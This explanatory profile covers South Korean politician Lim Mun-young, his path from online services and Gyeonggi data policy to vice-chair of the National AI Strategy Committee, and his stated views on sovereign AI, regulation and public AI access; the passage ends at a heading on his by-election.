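# Lim Mun-young: from IT writing and Gyeonggi digital policy to South Korea's AI strategy committee

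## Who is Lim Mun-young, and what did he do before his 2025 appointment?

Lim Mun-young (임문영), born in Gwangju in 1966, is a South Korean politician and former digital-policy official. From September 2025 to May 2026 he was the first full-time vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee. The president chairs the committee, which sets the country's AI strategy and coordinates the ministries. Lim now represents Gwangsan-eul, a constituency in Gwangju, in the National Assembly (Seo, 2026, *“광주 AI연구소·센터 건립”…임문영 의원, 앤트로픽에 제안*). Before joining the committee, he worked in online services and internet media, and then for Gyeonggi Province when Lee Jae-myung, now president, was its governor.

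English-language reports spell his name in several ways. Digital Today, a technology news site, has Lim Moon-young. The business newspaper Asia Economy used both Im Munyoung and Moonyoung Lim in a single article in May 2026. That article, published as the Democratic Party prepared to nominate him for parliament, is also the fullest summary of his career, though it dates few of his jobs. His main posts were:

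- **Early career (dates not established):** founding member of the internet company Nowcom; head of the iMBC Media Center; work on news at the National Assembly
- **Between 2018 and 2021:** Director of Information Policy and Director of Future Growth Policy, Gyeonggi Province (he held the second title by March 2020)
- **December 2022:** appointment to a Gyeonggi provincial agency
- **2025:** chair of the Democratic Party's Digital Special Committee during the presidential election
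- **September 2025 to May 2026:** full-time vice-chair, National AI Strategy Committee
- **Since 2026:** member of the National Assembly

### Online services and media

Lim studied political science at Yonsei University in Seoul, where he also earned a master's degree in communication and public relations. He later earned a doctorate in technology management at Hoseo University. He came to technology through online communities. Asia Economy reports that he belonged to those on HiTEL and Naunuri, two of the text-based services that South Koreans reached by dial-up modem in the 1990s, before most of them used the web. He then co-founded Nowcom, the company that ran Naunuri and later started the live-streaming service AfreecaTV.

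From there he moved into media management. He headed the Media Center at iMBC, the internet arm of the broadcaster MBC, and helped edit and run a news operation at the National Assembly. He came to government knowing how to run online services and publish on them, but none of the jobs listed here were in AI research or engineering. He has also written on technology, but Asia Economy's summary of his employers and offices names no books or columns.

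### Gyeonggi Province

Gyeonggi, the province surrounding Seoul, is South Korea's most populous, with over 13 million people. Lee Jae-myung, a lawyer and former mayor of Seongnam, governed it from 2018 to 2021. He narrowly lost the 2022 presidential election to Yoon Suk-yeol and won the presidency in June 2025, after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. As governor he was best known for a form of basic income that gave the province's 24-year-olds regular payments in a local currency, spendable only at shops in their own area.

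Under Lee, Lim was Director of Information Policy and Director of Future Growth Policy, responsible for policy on AI, big data and digital transformation. The second post was in the province's Economic Office, according to Asia Economy. The exact start and end dates of the two directorships are not established.

A 2020 job advertisement gives some idea of what a senior policy post in Gyeonggi involved. *Gyeonggi-do to Open Public Recruitment for Level 2 AI Industry Strategist Position*, by the reporter Lee Young-gyu, describes a fixed-term job equivalent to Grade 2, the second-highest of nine civil service grades. The strategist would help the governor make decisions, coordinate policy on robotics, AI and big data across departments, and look for new policies in fields such as drones and self-driving vehicles. A panel of 30 to 50 judges would interview candidates in a session open to the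 public online. This post was separate from Lim's but their remits overlapped, so not everything Gyeonggi did on AI in these years should be attributed to him.

The same caution applies to the province's best-known experiment with data, the "data dividend" of February 2020. Purchases on local-currency cards leave a record that has commercial value, and ordinarily the residents who make them receive none of that value. Gyeonggi Province (2020) announced that it was returning profits from the transaction data to residents, at 120 won for each of 360,000 cards used in 20 cities and counties between April and December 2019. The payments totalled 43.2 million won, at about ten US cents a card, so they could only be a demonstration. Governor Lee presented them as the start of an era of "data sovereignty", in which people have a claim on what others earn from their data. Lim was a director in the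 same administration within weeks of the payment, but that is not evidence that he designed it.

As Director of Future Growth Policy, Lim spoke for two other data programmes that spring. The first was a plan to provide large amounts of public and private data from April 2020. In Asia Economy's *Gyeonggi-do to Provide Vast Amounts of Public and Private Data Services*, he presented it as a step towards administration based on evidence from big data, which first required a provincial system to collect, analyse and use the data.

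The second programme, announced in May 2020, concerned welfare. When benefits require an application, people who do not know what they qualify for can miss out, and the records that would show their eligibility are held in separate offices. Gyeonggi planned a customised welfare service built on "My Data", the Korean term for arrangements that let people direct whoever holds their personal records to pass them to a service of their choice. The service could then use the combined records to match a person's circumstances to the available support. Lim argued in Asia Economy's *Gyeonggi-do to Provide Customized Welfare Services* that major countries were already revising the legal basis for My Data and that it was time to introduce such measures. South Korea's parliament had amended the country's main data laws that January.

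My Data and the dividend both start from the idea that people should benefit from the data they generate. The dividend paid them a token amount of cash, and the welfare service was meant to get them help they might otherwise have missed. Lim's remarks focus on the practical side of this agenda, but they are brief comments of the kind officials supply for announcements, and they do not show how much of either programme was his idea.

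His work for the province outlasted Lee's governorship. Asia Economy reported that Gyeonggi appointed him to one of its agencies in December 2022. The post was probably executive director of what the newspaper's English text calls the Gyeonggi Institute of Science & Technology Promotion, which the newspaper lists in a later summary of his career. By then the governor was Kim Dong-yeon, a former finance minister who, according to the World Economic Forum, took office on 1 July 2022. Lim was therefore more than Lee's personal aide, although Kim belonged to the same party as Lee.

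### The Democratic Party

Lim's clearest party role came in the 2025 presidential election, when he chaired the Democratic Party's Digital Special Committee and, according to Asia Economy, helped design the related campaign pledges. It is unclear whether he had a role in Lee's 2022 campaign.

Lee's main promise on AI was to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Lim's committee post connected him to that promise, but Asia Economy does not attribute any specific pledge to him, so it is uncertain how much of the AI platform he wrote. When the new government launched the National AI Strategy Committee that September, Asia Economy's *Presidential National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee Launched* introduced him as chief executive of an organisation called Future Transition. The committee he was joining was to turn the top-three pledge into a plan for the ministries.

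## How did he become vice-chair, and what did he do in the post?

Lim became vice-chair on 8 September 2025, when the committee held its inauguration and first plenary meeting in Seoul. Asia Economy reported that he promised a "mission-oriented organization" that would put speed and results first. It is unclear who announced his appointment or what reasons the government gave for it.

The government said more about the two people he would work with most closely. On 15 June 2025 President Lee made Ha Jung-woo the first senior presidential secretary for AI and future planning. Ha had headed the AI Innovation Center at Naver, South Korea's largest search company. Lee's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, announced the choice along with several security appointments, according to Son (2025) in *South Korean president Lee Jae-myung names deputy national security, AI advisers*. Eight days later Lee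 nominated Bae Kyung-hoon, president of LG AI Research, as minister of science and ICT. Bae's team had been building Exaone, LG's family of large language models, since 2021. Kang said he expected Bae to strengthen the country's competitiveness in AI alongside Ha, Ahn (2025) reported in *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership*.

Lim had no comparable technical record, but he had worked for Lee in Gyeonggi and on the 2025 campaign, which makes it easy to see him as a political choice. Choi Byung-ho, an AI specialist at Korea University, told Ahn that the government could not risk appointing "a generalist or bureaucrat" as science minister. Choi was talking about Bae's post, nearly three months before Lim took up his own, but Lim would have struggled to meet the same standard.

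That standard may not suit the vice-chair's job, which was mainly to get ministries to work together. The vice-chair of the previous committee, Yeom Jaeho, was a university president and scholar of public administration. When Lim left, an industry official told Digital Today that it would be hard to find a successor with both administrative experience and a technical specialty. Lim had administrative experience, and his years in online services gave him some technical expertise. Lee eventually chose a technologist, giving the post to Ha in August 2026, according to MLex (2026).

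### What the office could and could not do

Lee's predecessor, Yoon Suk-yeol, had already launched a presidential committee on AI on 26 September 2024, also to make South Korea one of the top three countries in AI. It had ten ministers and 30 members from outside government, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024).

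Lee's cabinet approved the regulation for a new committee on 2 September 2025, and it took effect two days later. Formally this was a new body, but in practice it replaced Yoon's, as MLex's *South Korea approves creation of reorganized, strengthened AI committee* (2025) noted. The law firm Shin & Kim (2025) compared the two:

| | National AI Committee (2024) | National AI Strategy Committee (2025) |
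|---|---|---|
| Members | 45 | 50 |
| Vice-chairs | One | Three |
| Vice-chair from outside government | Not full-time | Full-time |
| Remit | Main AI policies, research and investment strategy, infrastructure, regulation | The same, plus long-term national strategy, coordination between ministries, and checks on their progress and results |
| Council of AI officers | None | Vice-ministers and deputy heads of local governments |

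The ministers of defence, health, environment, labour and small business also joined. In Shin & Kim's interpretation, the old committee had mainly given advice, while the new one would be responsible for making sure policy was carried out.

Digital Today described AI policy under Lee as a triangle. Ha, the president's AI secretary, set the agenda, the committee designed policy for the whole government, and Bae's science ministry held the budgets and ran the projects. Bae was also one of the committee's other vice-chairs, but Lim, unlike him, did not run a ministry.

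Lim was responsible for the committee's daily work. Its steering committee met every two weeks, and Bae's first official act after taking over Lim's duties was to chair its eighteenth meeting. Lim could therefore bring officials together, shape the recommendations that went to the plenary and check what happened to them, but he could not spend the science ministry's money.

Lim also did not control the AI officers' council. The decree let the president name its chair, and the job went to the AI secretary, Ha. The council was to share information, help ministries coordinate, and monitor and evaluate how they carried out AI policy, according to *National AI Strategy Committee Ramps Up Activities* in Asia Business Daily (the English name of Asia Economy). Ha therefore held much of the committee's new power to check on ministries.

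The president could also give the committee unplanned work. On 26 September 2025, less than three weeks after the launch, fire broke out at the government's data centre in Daejeon. Workers were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a server room, to keep them away from the computers, when one sparked. All 709 government systems at the centre stopped, and full recovery took 95 days. Two days after the fire began, Lee ordered the committee to redesign how the state manages its information systems, according to the committee's report on the fire. The committee set up a task force on 30 September and presented its proposals the following February. By May 2026 the committee and the ministries had agreed to prioritise building 134 disaster-recovery systems for the Daejeon centre.

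### Making the AI Action Plan

The committee's main product in Lim's eight months was the AI Action Plan, which also serves as the government's official basic plan for AI from 2026 to 2028. At the launch meeting on 8 September, the committee settled the plan's outline of three "policy pillars" divided into twelve fields.

- **An ecosystem for AI innovation:** computing and data infrastructure (the "AI highway"), next-generation technology, talent, AI models, and regulatory reform
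- **AI across the whole country:** AX in industry, in public services and in the regions, along with AI in culture and in defence
- **A contribution to a global AI basic society:** the AI basic society at home, and international initiatives

Eight subcommittees of about ten people each were responsible for filling in the outline. They covered technology and infrastructure, industrial AX, public AX, data, society, global cooperation, science and talent, and defence and security. The committee added three task forces on 23 September, according to Jeonbuk National University's *Professor Kim Yun-young Appointed to National Top-Level AI Strategy Deliberative Body* (2025), and eventually had six. Lim also sought advice abroad. On 16 September he discussed the plan with the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who said he was willing to join a global advisory group if South Korea formed one.

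The National AI Strategy Committee's Action Plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), describes how it was drafted. The subcommittees and task forces held about 100 meetings in three months, and members spent two days debating the contents. A draft was ready in November. The committee then held a press conference on 15 December, briefed 330 organisations on 30 December and invited public comments. The plenary approved the final text on 25 February 2026. The government had promised the finished plan by November, so consultation and revision added about three months.

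The final version contains 99 tasks, divided into 326 recommendations. Most name a lead ministry and a deadline, usually a specific quarter. The science ministry leads on 121 of the recommendations, more than a third. The education ministry has 32, the industry ministry 31 and the interior ministry 25. The committee gave itself only nine, so almost all of Lim's plan depended on other bodies' staff and budgets.

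The recommendations vary greatly in ambition. One is for the interior ministry to improve quality standards for public data. Another is for the science ministry to found a national "superintelligence" research institute by the end of 2026, to work on artificial general intelligence and other frontier technology.

Copyright was among the hardest subjects to settle in the plan. AI developers want to train models on books, music and articles without negotiating with every owner. Creators generally want developers to ask first, because creators have little bargaining power once a model has been trained. A rule of "use first, compensate later" therefore favours the developers.

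The final plan keeps that rule but restricts it. The government is to support trade in licences where a market for them exists. Elsewhere, it is to help owners exercise a right to refuse AI training, and developers may use a work first and pay later only if its owner has not refused. This protects creators who know about the right and can use it, but they still have to object, and a writer who never hears of the system is treated as having consented. It is unclear how much the public comments shaped this compromise.

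The security section also restricts the National Intelligence Service, which is to centre its AI security work on national security. The agency may act on private-sector matters only when the responsible ministry asks for help, and it must report its AI activities and spending to the National Assembly through the usual legal procedures. The wording looks like a response to fears that an intelligence agency could use AI security to gain access to civilian networks.

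### The funnel strategy

Many of the plan's 326 recommendations need several ministries to act together. In an interview on 29 December 2025, published as AJP's *Korea confident in AI sovereignty* (2026), Lim explained how he would handle this with what he called the "funnel strategy". Each ministry would receive a role, responsibilities and a deadline, and the results would flow back into the committee. Ministries would have to cooperate because their work met at the same point. To guard against ministries ignoring the process, Lim planned to measure their performance with indicators and have Ha's council of AI officers monitor them.

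Data centres show why he thought this necessary. They need land, building permits and a lot of electricity, and the science ministry controls none of these. The plan therefore required it to write a national data-centre strategy by mid-2026 with the ministries for climate and energy, land, culture and oceans. By the same date, the climate ministry was to work with the science ministry on energy incentives for foreign companies that build outside the Seoul region.

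In spring 2026 the committee gained some influence over ministries' appraisals and budgets, which often matter more to officials than recommendations. Lee Na-yeon (2026) of ZDNet Korea reported that in April the government added an indicator on AX to its annual appraisal of ministries. The committee also advised ministries on new AI research projects for the 2027 budget and planned to look for overlapping investments. But these measures were only partly in place when Lim left, and days later, in mid-May, the committee was still discussing how to apply the new indicator.

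Meanwhile, ministries continued to disagree. The science ministry wanted a special law to ease the rules on AI data centres, and the climate and trade ministries disagreed over it, according to Financial News' *AI Policy Chiefs Enter Election Race, Raising Fears of a Leadership Vacuum* (2026), published on 6 May. The article also described efforts to attract foreign AI researchers as split among five ministries. The data-centre bill had still passed the National Assembly by 14 May, but it is unclear whether the committee helped settle the dispute.

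### One task from start to finish

K-Moonshot, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, passed through most stages of the process while Lim was in office. The Action Plan required the science ministry to produce a strategy for it by the end of March 2026. The strategy had to combine research data, GPUs, AI models and automated laboratories in one national platform, and pick difficult scientific problems for researchers to solve with these resources.

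The ministry met the deadline more than a month early. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *AI시대 과학기술 경쟁력 대도약을 위한 K-문샷 추진전략(안)* (2026) proposes to double research productivity by 2030. The ministry would measure this by South Korea's share of the most-cited 1% of scientific papers, which it aims to raise from 4.1% in 2023 to 8.2%. The programme is meant to complete twelve national missions in eight fields by 2035. The missions include ten blockbuster drugs developed with AI and a demonstration fusion reactor.

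But the strategy is dated 25 February, the day the plenary approved the Action Plan, so the ministry must have been working on it well before the assignment became official. Meeting this deadline therefore shows that the committee and the ministry had coordinated their plans, not that the committee could make a reluctant ministry act.

Lim made his third regional inspection on 28 April, after visits to the south-east and south-west. In Daejeon, he inspected work on a new national supercomputer at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information and discussed progress on the K-Moonshot platform. In the afternoon he went to Osong, a centre of the medical industry, to review a joint drug development project of the health and science ministries. Digital Today reported that companies there asked for help obtaining foundation models for biology, which are large general-purpose models trained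 on biological data.

At the same time, the ministries were assessing their own progress for the first quarterly review. The committee later listed the K-Moonshot strategy among its achievements in a report on its first year. Money Today's *What has President Lee Jae-myung's direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished* (2026) summarised that report in September.

The Action Plan also told the science ministry to found a national institute for AI in science by the end of March 2026. In the September report, the committee listed its support for planning the institute as an achievement. It didn't mention the institute opening, so the institute probably hadn't opened by then.

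### The first-quarter review

The committee published the results of the review on 14 May 2026, two days after Lim formally left to run for parliament. The review covered his last full quarter in the post and found 288 of the 326 recommendations, or 88%, on schedule. Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee* (2026), a machine-translated article whose headline misspells Bae's name, describes the process. In April, 31 lead ministries and agencies assessed their own work, and experts in the committee's subcommittees, which by then numbered 13, then examined the assessments.

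Self-assessment is a weak start for the review because each ministry has an interest in reporting progress and knows far more about its own projects than an outside expert does. The expert stage partly corrects for this, but the experts sat on the committee that had written the plan, and the committee also stood to gain from a good result.

The deadlines matter even more in reading the figure, because only 81 recommendations were due by the end of March. Even if ministries had completed all 81, at least 207 of the 288 recommendations counted as "on schedule" were not yet due. For these, "on schedule" meant that preparations seemed to be going well. The 185 recommendations due between April and December 2026 will be a harder test.

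The committee marked the other 38 for improvement. Digital Today saw them as a burden for Bae, who inherited the follow-up. For some, ministries added details requested in the original recommendation. Ministries that shared a task arranged to work together, and the participants agreed that they needed to do more to secure funding for 2027. The committee's new powers were supposed to address both coordination and funding.

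### GPUs

In September 2025 the government wanted a new National AI Computing Center to have 15,000 advanced GPUs by 2028 and 50,000 by 2030. To attract private investors, it dropped a requirement that half the centre's AI chips be South Korean and raised the limit on private ownership from 49% to over 70%. Under the Action Plan, the science ministry was to obtain at least 50,000 GPUs by the end of 2028, two years earlier than the government had intended.

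Lim often used a larger number. In his December interview he said that plans to secure 260,000 GPUs had given policymakers and the public confidence that South Korea could compete. The figure comes from an October 2025 agreement with the American chipmaker Nvidia, and most of the chips were for private companies such as Samsung and Naver. Because it covers what the whole country might acquire, it is not directly comparable with the government's own target.

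By the first-quarter review the government had distributed 13,000 GPUs, about a quarter of the 50,000. According to Asia Business Daily, 4,000 went to companies, universities and research institutes, 3,000 to national projects, and 3,000 to teams developing independent South Korean foundation models. The article does not account for the remaining 3,000. The distribution followed a plan the government approved in December 2025. In March 2026 the government invited companies to bid to buy, install and run the next large batch. The committee set the target and tracked progress towards it, but Bae's ministry was responsible for obtaining the chips.

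## What does he say about sovereign AI, regulation and risk?

Most of what Lim has said publicly about AI comes from an interview with AJP on 29 December 2025, a speech in Dubai on 3 February 2026 and an interview with Financial News on 9 March. He was vice-chair each time, so he was also speaking for the government. The English text of the December interview is an edited AI translation, so its wording may not match his exactly.

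### Sovereign AI as choice and control

Lim said sovereign AI was about "choice and control", not about using only domestic products. He argued that a country without its own technology is exposed when foreign companies raise prices or cut off supply, so South Korea should maintain its own models and use foreign ones where they make sense. He compared this to national defence, where South Korea buys fighter jets from the United States but operates them itself.

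The comparison fits some AI models better than others. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download it and run it on their own servers, much as an air force flies a jet from its own base. But the developers of most leading American models keep them on computers they control, and customers use them over the internet. Those customers can lose access overnight, whereas an air force could keep flying a jet until it needed parts.

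Something close to this happened in June 2026, six months after Lim described the danger, when the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models and the company suspended those models. The controls were short-lived, but Ha Jung-woo, who had Lim's old job by August, warned that they could return at any time, according to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026).

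His comparison leaves out chips. South Korean developers train their models largely on Nvidia's GPUs, and US export rules cover those too. A domestic model would protect the country if a foreign developer withdrew its service, but not if the US restricted the hardware. A chip ban would take longer to have an effect, since installed GPUs would keep running, but it would stop South Korea from expanding its computing capacity. The government had also weakened one source of demand for local alternatives when it dropped the rule that half the chips in its new computing centre be South Korean. South Korea has some leverage, because Samsung and SK hynix make memory that Nvidia's AI chips need.

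Control is also less useful if the domestic model is much worse than the foreign one. Ha wants the government to review whether its national foundation model project still serves its purpose and can narrow the gap with the best models. Ahn Cheol-soo, an opposition lawmaker who founded a software company, goes further. In The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party*, he argues that South Korea should build AI for particular applications that suit its strengths, instead of focusing on sovereign AI alone.

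Lim's mixed approach leaves room for this, but he did not say which uses need a South Korean model. In *What are the minimum requirements for sovereign AI?*, Im (2026) names core areas such as defence and finance, where a cut-off during a crisis could paralyse the state. This goal is narrower than Lim's and a better guide to where public money should go first.

### Industry support before regulation

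The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. The Act merged 19 bills, according to the OECD. It provides for a national AI plan, a national AI committee, an AI safety institute, and support for research and data infrastructure.

The Act also requires companies offering generative AI to tell users that they are dealing with AI and to label what it produces. Systems count as "high-impact" if they can seriously affect people's rights or safety in areas such as hiring, lending, medicine and education. Companies with such systems must manage the risks, be able to explain results and ensure human oversight. Separate safety duties apply to models trained with more computing power than a threshold set by decree.

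When Lim spoke to AJP, these duties were due to take effect in less than four weeks, and start-ups worried that the rules would stifle innovation. He replied that policy should be judged by whether it suits the country's stage of development. South Korea was still short of data centres and power, he said, so leading with regulation would put "the cart before the horse". For now, he wanted the law to help make up for 20 years of underinvestment, which he said had left a "technology debt".

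The statute imposes duties, although Lim called it a law for promotion. In September 2025, Asia Economy reported plans for a "grace period". The duties have applied since January 2026, but the government said it would hold off on fines for at least a year. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is unlikely to worry a large company.

The Act's text was already close to what Lim wanted. Yang Seung-yeop describes it in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025) as a mix of the European approach, which stresses fundamental rights, and the American one, which stresses industry. He finds it leans towards industry.

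Lim's claim that South Korea is at an early stage is true of building AI but not of using it. Jang Ji-yeon of the Korea Labor Institute, in *이재명 정부의 인공지능(AI) 진흥 정책* (2025), cites a Bank of Korea finding that 51.8% of South Korean workers had used generative AI for work, about twice the American share. Adoption by companies is harder to measure. OECD figures put it at 28% of firms with ten or more employees, the highest share among its members, while a stricter South Korean survey of larger companies found 6% in 2023. But many people already use these systems or are subject to decisions made with them, so a shortage of data centres doesn't justify leaving people such as job applicants unprotected.

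Several lawmakers now want stronger safeguards. In the six weeks to 3 August 2026, members of the National Assembly proposed nine amendments to the Act, according to Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. The proposals for tighter rules came from the ruling party, the conservative opposition and the left:

- **Dangerous models:** Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. His office argues that the Act has only general provisions on high-impact AI.
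- **Agents:** Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do, and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.
- **Public bodies:** Chae Hyun-il, also of the Democratic Party, would require security reviews before public institutions use AI.
- **Work:** Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party would extend the high-impact category to AI that strongly influences job placement, the allocation of tasks or personnel decisions.

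Other amendments would ease the rules, for example by exempting simple edits such as colour correction from labelling. Lim was right that "regulation or promotion" is too simple a choice. But the bills on agents and dangerous models address risks that grow as the technology improves, and waiting for the industry to catch up does not reduce those risks.

Enforcement is a more immediate weakness. All eight employees handling high-impact AI at the National Information Society Agency also have other duties, as Choi Hyo-gyeong (2026) reported in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직*. The agency's head told lawmakers in October that he would consider adding staff. The Korean AI Safety Institute had six technical evaluators, compared with 200 at its British counterpart and 34 at its American one, according to Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026).

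The 2027 budget proposal, drawn up after Lim left, gives over 6 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure and 27.4 billion won to safety and trust. Lee Ju-hee, a ruling-party lawmaker, asked whether the government was pressing only the accelerator, and the science ministry promised a safety plan for December, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). The ratio overstates the imbalance, because GPUs and data centres cost far more than evaluators. But six evaluators are very few for a country that wants to rank in the top three in AI. Even if the government accepts Lim's order of priorities, it has to train people to apply the safeguards before it needs them.

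### Cheap access and the AI basic society

Lim's argument for the AI basic society starts with the rising price of the best AI subscriptions. He told AJP that the country is entering an era of "knowledge inflation", in which advanced knowledge could go only to those who can pay. He compared the government's aim to King Sejong's creation of Hangul, the Korean alphabet, in the fifteenth century. Before Hangul, Koreans had to learn Chinese characters to read and write, and few commoners had the time.

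He repeated the comparison at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, adding Korea's early use of movable metal type. Digital Today reported that in the speech he called AI a turning point as great as the invention of writing and said South Korea would offer the world its own model of AX across all industries.

He wanted the government to do more than hand out vouchers for AI services. It could provide start-ups and small businesses with free or low-cost base models, such as large language models and models that also interpret images. His example was a restaurant owner who uploads sales data and has AI file the taxes, track when health certificates expire and suggest a dish for customers in their forties.

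Unlike an alphabet, which is free to use once people have learned it and can't be withdrawn, an AI model needs servers and electricity for every answer, and whoever runs it can change its answers. Free access would therefore be a permanent public expense, and users would depend on the operator. The operator might also make mistakes, and someone would have to pay the penalty if the AI misfiled the restaurant's taxes.

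The government now faces that question with "AI for All", a public service due to launch in December 2026. In October, the opposition lawmaker Kim Jang-gyeom gave the example of an elderly person who gets wrong information from the service about claiming a basic pension. It is unclear who would be liable, because several companies and models are involved. The National Assembly's research service thought it would be difficult for the state to compensate users directly. Bae, the science minister, replied that the service has an identifiable operator and that he would clarify how the companies share responsibility, according to Seo and Ahn (2026), in *"모두의 AI 오류 피해 누가 배상하나"*.

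In March Lim took the same idea of access and applied it to public services. In Financial News' *The key task for becoming a Top 3 in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he pointed out that the state already uses people's data to collect taxes and call them up for military service, but makes them apply separately for each welfare benefit. He wanted AI to identify who qualifies and provide the benefit without an application, starting with services for vulnerable groups. He also described a single website for all public services, from welfare to criminal matters.

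This goes further than the welfare service he promoted in Gyeonggi, which relied on people directing the transfer of their own records. Lim now expected an opt-out system, in which the government would use a person's data unless that person objected. People would no longer miss out on benefits they didn't know about, but anyone unaware of the right to object would have their records combined without having agreed to it. The two groups probably overlap. Lim accepted that "social consensus has to come first", though he did not explain how the government would know when it had been reached.

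### Data in the capital, computing in the provinces

All of this needs electricity, and Lim proposed *gyeong-su, hyang-san*, meaning data in the capital region and computing in the provinces. This follows China's approach of processing data from its crowded eastern cities in western regions with more power. Lim distinguished between data centres for training and for inference. Training a large model uses enormous amounts of electricity over weeks or months, but no user is waiting for a reply, so the centre can be far from Seoul. Inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests, sometimes needs a fast response, so he would put smaller inference centres in cities and control their number. AI could also help by predicting how energy supply changes with the hour and season and directing power where it is needed.

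The case for training in the provinces is strong, but the case for inference in cities is weaker in South Korea than in China because the distances are so short. A signal can travel through optical fibre from Seoul to Gwangju, about 270 kilometres away, and back in roughly three milliseconds, while a chatbot often takes seconds to finish an answer. Some uses, such as controlling factory machines, need computers close by, but many of those factories are in the provinces. South Korea could therefore move more of its computing out of the capital than Lim proposed.

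Even after sites for data centres are chosen, the government must decide how they connect to the grid and what they pay for electricity. Data centres often start up in stages and take years to reach full load. Jeong Chi-yeon of the Electronic Times reported that the Democratic Party lawmaker Eo Gi-gu asked the government in October 2026 to reflect this in the basic electricity charge and to finalise the technical rules for grid connection soon. The connection rules were still unfinished ten months after Lim set out his plan.

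### A "third zone" and a Korean OpenAI

Lim's largest ambition was for South Korea to form an independent "third zone" between American and Chinese dominance. He argued that few other countries have every layer of the industry: semiconductors, software, services and data. Its advantages were experience with digital government and a world-class manufacturing sector, so he wanted the committee to put more weight on "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines.

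In March he said that being in the top three would mean having companies like OpenAI or Anthropic, larger than South Korea's biggest exporters of chips, ships or cars. He cited valuations of $840 billion for OpenAI and $380 billion for Anthropic, and named three South Korean start-ups as evidence of potential: Rebellions and FuriosaAI, which design AI chips, and Upstage, which develops language models.

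The starting point was far behind. Jang collected these figures, which predate the Lee government:

| | United States | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 1 |
| Very large AI models, 2020–2024 | 128 | 95 | 14 |
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109.1 billion | $9.3 billion | $1.3 billion |

South Korea has made some progress since. A presentation by Taewon Kim, a director of AI policy research, includes LG's Exaone 4.0 in a chart of leading models from 2025 (Kim, 2025). The government has committed about 530 billion won to its national foundation models by 2027, but that is only about $355 million, and five teams were to share the programme. It also plans a fund of more than 100 trillion won over five years for AI, chips, biotechnology and other strategic industries. South Korea has a better chance of leading in physical AI than of matching OpenAI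 at general models, because its factories can supply data that American software companies lack.

Company value is also a poor measure of progress toward Lim's stated goals for sovereign AI. A South Korean company could become enormously valuable while depending on American chips, and a less valuable one could keep a hospital or an army running if foreign technology were cut off. His goals may even conflict, because private developers will find it harder to charge for their base models if the state gives good ones away.

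His remarks on talent show a similar tension. At a meeting with the speaker of the National Assembly, Lim said that "fairness and equal distribution alone" would not solve some of the problems, Digital Today reported. He called for a more competitive system that would recognise practical achievements as well as degrees and papers. One can favour both competition in producing AI and equality in using it, but the government then needs a way to share the winners' gains.

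### Safety, misuse and jobs

Lim has said much less about the dangers of AI. In Dubai he said that South Korea's model would rest on "AI ethical norms that safeguard democratic values", but he did not specify the norms. The next day he met Omar Sultan Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates. Digital Today reported that the two sides agreed to respond jointly to security and ethics issues raised by Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but gave no details of what they would do.

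He also discussed AI safety cooperation and Anthropic's entry into the South Korean market with Ben Mann, a co-founder of the company. Venture Square's *National AI Strategy Committee Vice Chairman Lim Moon-young meets with Antropic* describes the meeting but does not quote him. The December and March interviews and the report of the Dubai speech do not cover loss of human control over AI, its use in cyberattacks or weapons, or the work of the Korean AI Safety Institute. AJP did not ask about these subjects in its published questions, so his views on them are unknown.

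The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, has been much more direct. He argued in November 2026 that AI risk is only beginning and that people who never use AI can become its victims. He wants a place where the public can raise new worries about AI, according to Kim Dong-won (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. Cheaper access, Lim's main social remedy, would not help someone harmed by another person's use of AI.

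Lim's clearest warning is about inequality. On 26 October 2026, by then a member of the National Assembly, he said that AI could raise productivity but concentrate the gains among a few, and could widen gaps between companies, regions and social classes. Nam Hyuk-woo (2026) reported in *임문영 의원, 여야 35인과 '국회 AI 미래전환' 출범…산업AX·사회격차 해소 입법 추진* that Lim promised to turn the views of industry, labour, academics and civic groups into legislation. The research group he launched that day covers jobs and income, but he gave no forecast of job losses.

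The evidence on jobs was mixed when Jang reviewed it in 2025. One estimate was that AI could automate the work of 9.8% of South Korean workers and make another 15.9% more productive, while a different method gave about 25% for each group. Jang knew of no study that had found AI reducing employment in South Korea. But the employment rate for people aged 15 to 29 had fallen for 16 months in a row, to 45.1% in August 2025, and she thought companies expecting progress in AI were hiring fewer new workers. She also doubted that physical AI would restore manufacturing jobs, because more automation means fewer simple production jobs. Physical AI, the industry Lim is most hopeful about, could therefore succeed and still widen the gaps he warned about.

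## Why did he leave the committee, and what has he done since?

Lim resigned from the committee to run for parliament. Min Hyung-bae, the Democratic Party lawmaker for Gwangsan-eul, had given up the seat to run for mayor of a new "integrated special city", formed by merging Gwangju with South Jeolla Province on 1 July 2026. The by-election was on 3 June, the same day as nationwide local elections. The party recruited Lim in early May, as ZDNet Korea reported on 6 May, and he left the committee on 12 May. Some English reports say he "was dismissed", but this only means that his appointment formally ended.

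### The by-election

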